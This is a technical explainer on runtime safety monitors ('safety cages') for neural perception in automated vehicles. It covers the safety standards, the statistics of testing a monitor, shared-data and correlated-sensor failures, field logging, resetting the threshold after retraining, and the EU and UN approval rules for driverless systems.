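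UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole product and lists topics the case must address, but it sets no pass/fail threshold for a monitor. The case must explain how the vehicle detects that it has left its ODD and what it does then. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims, so that data from the road can show when a claim is false.

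A team can use these overlapping frameworks together. ISO 21448 guides the team from the hazard to an acceptance criterion, ISO/PAS 8800 organises the development of the AI component, and AMLAS provides a template for that component's safety argument. For a driverless vehicle, UL 4600 then helps an assessor find gaps in the complete safety case.

### Who monitors the monitor?

A learned monitor has training data, a test set and blind spots, like the model it checks. If the model is too unreliable to trust alone, the monitor seems to need its own monitor, and so on without end.

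One answer is that the monitor, like the model, can be much less reliable than the system as a whole. In the invented risk budget, the model mishandles 20% of unfamiliar objects and the cage is allowed to miss 5% of those, so 1% of unfamiliar objects get past both.

However, this saves little testing. Showing directly that the combined system mishandles less than 1% of unfamiliar objects takes 299 objects without a failure. Testing the monitor takes 59 objects that the model mishandles, and collecting those takes about 295 unfamiliar objects. If the monitor's misses were independent of the model's errors, any 59 unfamiliar objects would do. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to assume independence, because it would cut the test to a fifth of its size.

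There are four common ways to argue that the monitor is easier to trust than the model:

- **A simpler task.** Checking whether something solid is ahead is easier than recognising a pedestrian. This does not clearly apply to a novelty detector, since recognising everything unfamiliar may be harder than recognising pedestrians.
- **Diverse data and sensors.** A monitor that uses other recordings, or lidar instead of a camera, may make different mistakes.
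- **Rules that nobody trained.** Engineers can inspect a geometric rule and work out when it fails.
- **A verified fallback.** Engineers may be able to prove that a simple controller stops the vehicle safely. The York review describes switching software that calculates which states a system can reach in the next moments, and hands control to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous.

### When the monitor and the model share training data

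Suppose the people who labelled the example brake's training images drew pedestrian boxes around life-size figures on bus-shelter posters. The detector learns to classify these figures as pedestrians, and an autoencoder trained on the contents of the same boxes learns to rebuild them accurately. On a bend, where a bus shelter is briefly straight ahead, the detector reports a pedestrian, the monitor accepts the input and the car brakes unnecessarily.

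The simpler task does not help, because the poster does resemble the training data and the autoencoder is doing its task correctly. A second set of images with better labels might not help much either, since an autoencoder trained only on images of real people can probably still reconstruct a good photograph of a person.

Lidar offers more protection because the poster is flat. A rule could reject any "pedestrian" whose lidar points lie in one plane. Engineers would have to check that the rule does not also reject a person carrying a mattress, or someone so far away that only a few points fall on them.

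The verified fallback never starts, because the monitor has raised no alarm. A second path that runs all the time, such as the lidar algorithm of Bansal and colleagues, would help if the network had overlooked an obstacle, but here it might only confirm that something solid is ahead.

Networks trained on the same data can still make different errors. SMIRK's detector and autoencoder learned from the same three human figures, yet the detector recognised the construction worker and the autoencoder often rejected him. The risk of a shared error is greatest where the data contain a mistake that both networks can learn, or where a misleading object closely resembles a familiar one.

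Different sensors can also fail together. Suppose a learned monitor misses 50 of 1,000 harmful cases, and a lidar rule misses 20% of the cases it checks. If the failures are independent, both miss 10 cases. But if 30 of the 50 occur in heavy spray that also blinds the lidar, both miss those 30 and 20% of the other 20, for a total of 34. An assessor should therefore ask how many cases both checks missed, which engineers can count only if they test both on the same events.

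### Can a monitor carry an integrity level?

ISO 26262 assigns each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development. The example brake's ghost braking is rated S2 for severity and C2 for controllability. If another car is behind for much of the driving time, the standard's table gives ASIL B.

Engineers can develop the monitor's software and hardware to that level. They can protect its memory, check that it responds on time and regularly feed it a stored image that it should reject. If the score for that image changes, something has broken. This test can show that the monitor has stopped working, but it does not measure how well a working monitor detects new objects.

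A monitor's integrity level is weak evidence of its detection rate. The target for level D is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A monitor could run on hardware that meets this target and still miss one unfamiliar object in 20 because its learned weights are not good enough.

ISO 26262 allows developers to give the monitor the integrity level and leave the neural network at ordinary quality management (QM), but only if the two are sufficiently independent and each satisfies the original requirement by itself. The standard calls splitting a requirement in this way decomposition.

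A suppressing cage has trouble meeting the second condition. To prevent ghost braking on its own, it would have to reject every false detection, including a familiar-looking shadow that a novelty detector accepts. It cannot satisfy a requirement to brake for pedestrians, because it can only remove detections. The split works better with an independent obstacle detector, provided the requirement concerns obstacles large enough for it to detect.

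### Logging and sorting rejections

The safety case depends on estimates about the road that engineers can check only after release. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the field monitoring in Clause 13 of ISO 21448 is meant to check whether the estimate of the remaining risk was correct and to find new risks as the world changes. They point out that an ageing sensor can also change the data, even if the road stays the same.

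A cage produces records that help keep the safety case valid after release, but far too many to examine one by one. At ten frames a second and a false-rejection rate of 1%, a car records 360 false rejections an hour. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, the fleet records 3.6 million a day. Engineers have to group successive frames into encounters, and should first examine the ones where the cage changed what the car did.

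They can then sort the encounters by cause:

| What they find | What they do |
|---|---|
| Familiar object, correct output | Look for a group that the monitor often rejects, and adjust the monitor |
| Unfamiliar object, correct output | Record it and check that the model handles similar objects |
| Unfamiliar object, harmful output | Add it to the known hazardous scenarios and find a remedy |
| Conditions outside the ODD | Improve the check that should have switched the function off |
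| Dirty or ageing sensor | Clean or replace it, and check the rest of the fleet |

The log of rejected inputs leaves out the anomalies the cage missed, because the cage accepted them. Engineers also need random samples of ordinary driving, disagreements between sensors, driver interventions and accident reports to find these. If a fleet uploads only rejections, the number of reported problems could fall because the monitor is missing more of them.

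If the example brake mistakes kangaroos for people, the first clear recording of this error makes it a known hazardous scenario under SOTIF. It remains one until tests show that the fix works.

Engineers can use a safety performance indicator to decide when the evidence contradicts the safety case. Suppose the case assumes that the cage suppresses detections of at most two real pedestrians per million kilometres, and the fleet records seven in its first million. If the assumption were true and the events independent, the chance of seven or more would be below 0.5%. The engineers should treat the assumption as false even if all seven pedestrians were unhurt.

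Some changes are too gradual to show up in single rejections. The York review describes the use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare whole sets of data. For anomaly scores, the test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_a \left| F_{\text{release}}(a) - F_{\text{now}}(a) \right|$$

Here *F*(*a*) is the share of scores at or below *a*. If 90% of scores were below 0.003 at release and only 78% are now, *D* is at least 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.004, the rejection rate may hardly have changed yet, even though the typical input has become less familiar to the model.

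### Retraining and resetting the threshold

According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, retraining can involve the monitor as well as the model. If engineers add kangaroos to the monitor's familiar data first, the cage starts to accept them while the detector still misclassifies them as pedestrians. Engineers should update the monitor only together with a detector that handles kangaroos correctly.

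A new detector can also make the old cut-off useless. Suppose a cage uses the energy score and rejects anything above −4. With the old detector, pedestrians score about −10 and strange objects about −3. The new detector produces larger class scores, so pedestrians score about −18 and strange objects about −9. The new scores separate the two groups better, but the old cut-off now accepts both. Drivers would not notice the problem, because false rejections would almost disappear. A cut-off near −13 would again accept pedestrians and reject strange objects.

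Changing the detector can change the share of harmful cases that the cage catches, even if the cage uses an autoencoder that still gives the same image crop the same score. This is because the new detector may draw different boxes and make different errors. The engineers therefore have to repeat the tests behind all four claims. Logged objects used for retraining no longer count as unfamiliar, so the engineers need new ones for the test.

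### EU requirements

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the main EU rules for approving driverless systems. They cover vehicles that operate in a set area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

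The regulation separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which covers hazards from false or missed detections, conditions such as fog and low sun, and foreseeable misuse. Operational safety therefore closely matches SOTIF. The manufacturer has to explain how the design achieves both. The regulation's examples are falling back to a partial system, redundancy, diverse systems for the same function, and limiting or removing the automated function. A safety cage is not among these examples, but it could support several of them.

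The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system and uses spot checks and tests to verify the safety argument. Even after approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. If a new software version changes a unit's function in a way that matters for the regulation, the manufacturer also has to change the unit's identification. A retrained detector could easily make such a change.

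As published in 2022, the rules on reporting from vehicles in use set these deadlines:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A collision, with the system engaged, that causes an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold | Without delay |
| Driving outside the ODD, or failing to reach a necessary minimal risk condition, if the manufacturer has to remedy the problem | One month |
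| A modification to address a newly found, significant safety issue with unreasonable risk, including any unanticipated scenario | One month |
| Combined figures for the listed occurrences, per hour or kilometre | Every year |

The yearly report has to show that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-release assessment. A manufacturer whose safety case relies on a cage would need the cage's field data to show this, even though the list does not explicitly mention a monitor's rejections.

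In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended Annex III, which contains the assessment and reporting rules, and added an annex on valet parking. Manufacturers therefore have to work from the consolidated text of 24 March 2026. The amendment also removed the limit on vehicle numbers for valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, gives the small-series limit as 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

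### UN requirements

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted worldwide rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for those, including the United States, that bring such rules into their own law.

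Neither text binds manufacturers by itself yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of No. 185 on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. Each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of the global regulation, or explain why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

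UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life. They will also have to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and that they continuously monitor and report its performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the global regulation requires a comprehensive safety case and validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

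None of these summaries prescribes a safety cage. A manufacturer could presumably argue that a driverless system is safe without one, but it would still have to explain how the vehicle handles input that its perception model does not recognise.

UNECE's rules for level 2 driver assistance require less of the system. UNECE states that such a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions and that the driver must always be in control.

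The working group on the UN rules for driverless systems plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules but cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.
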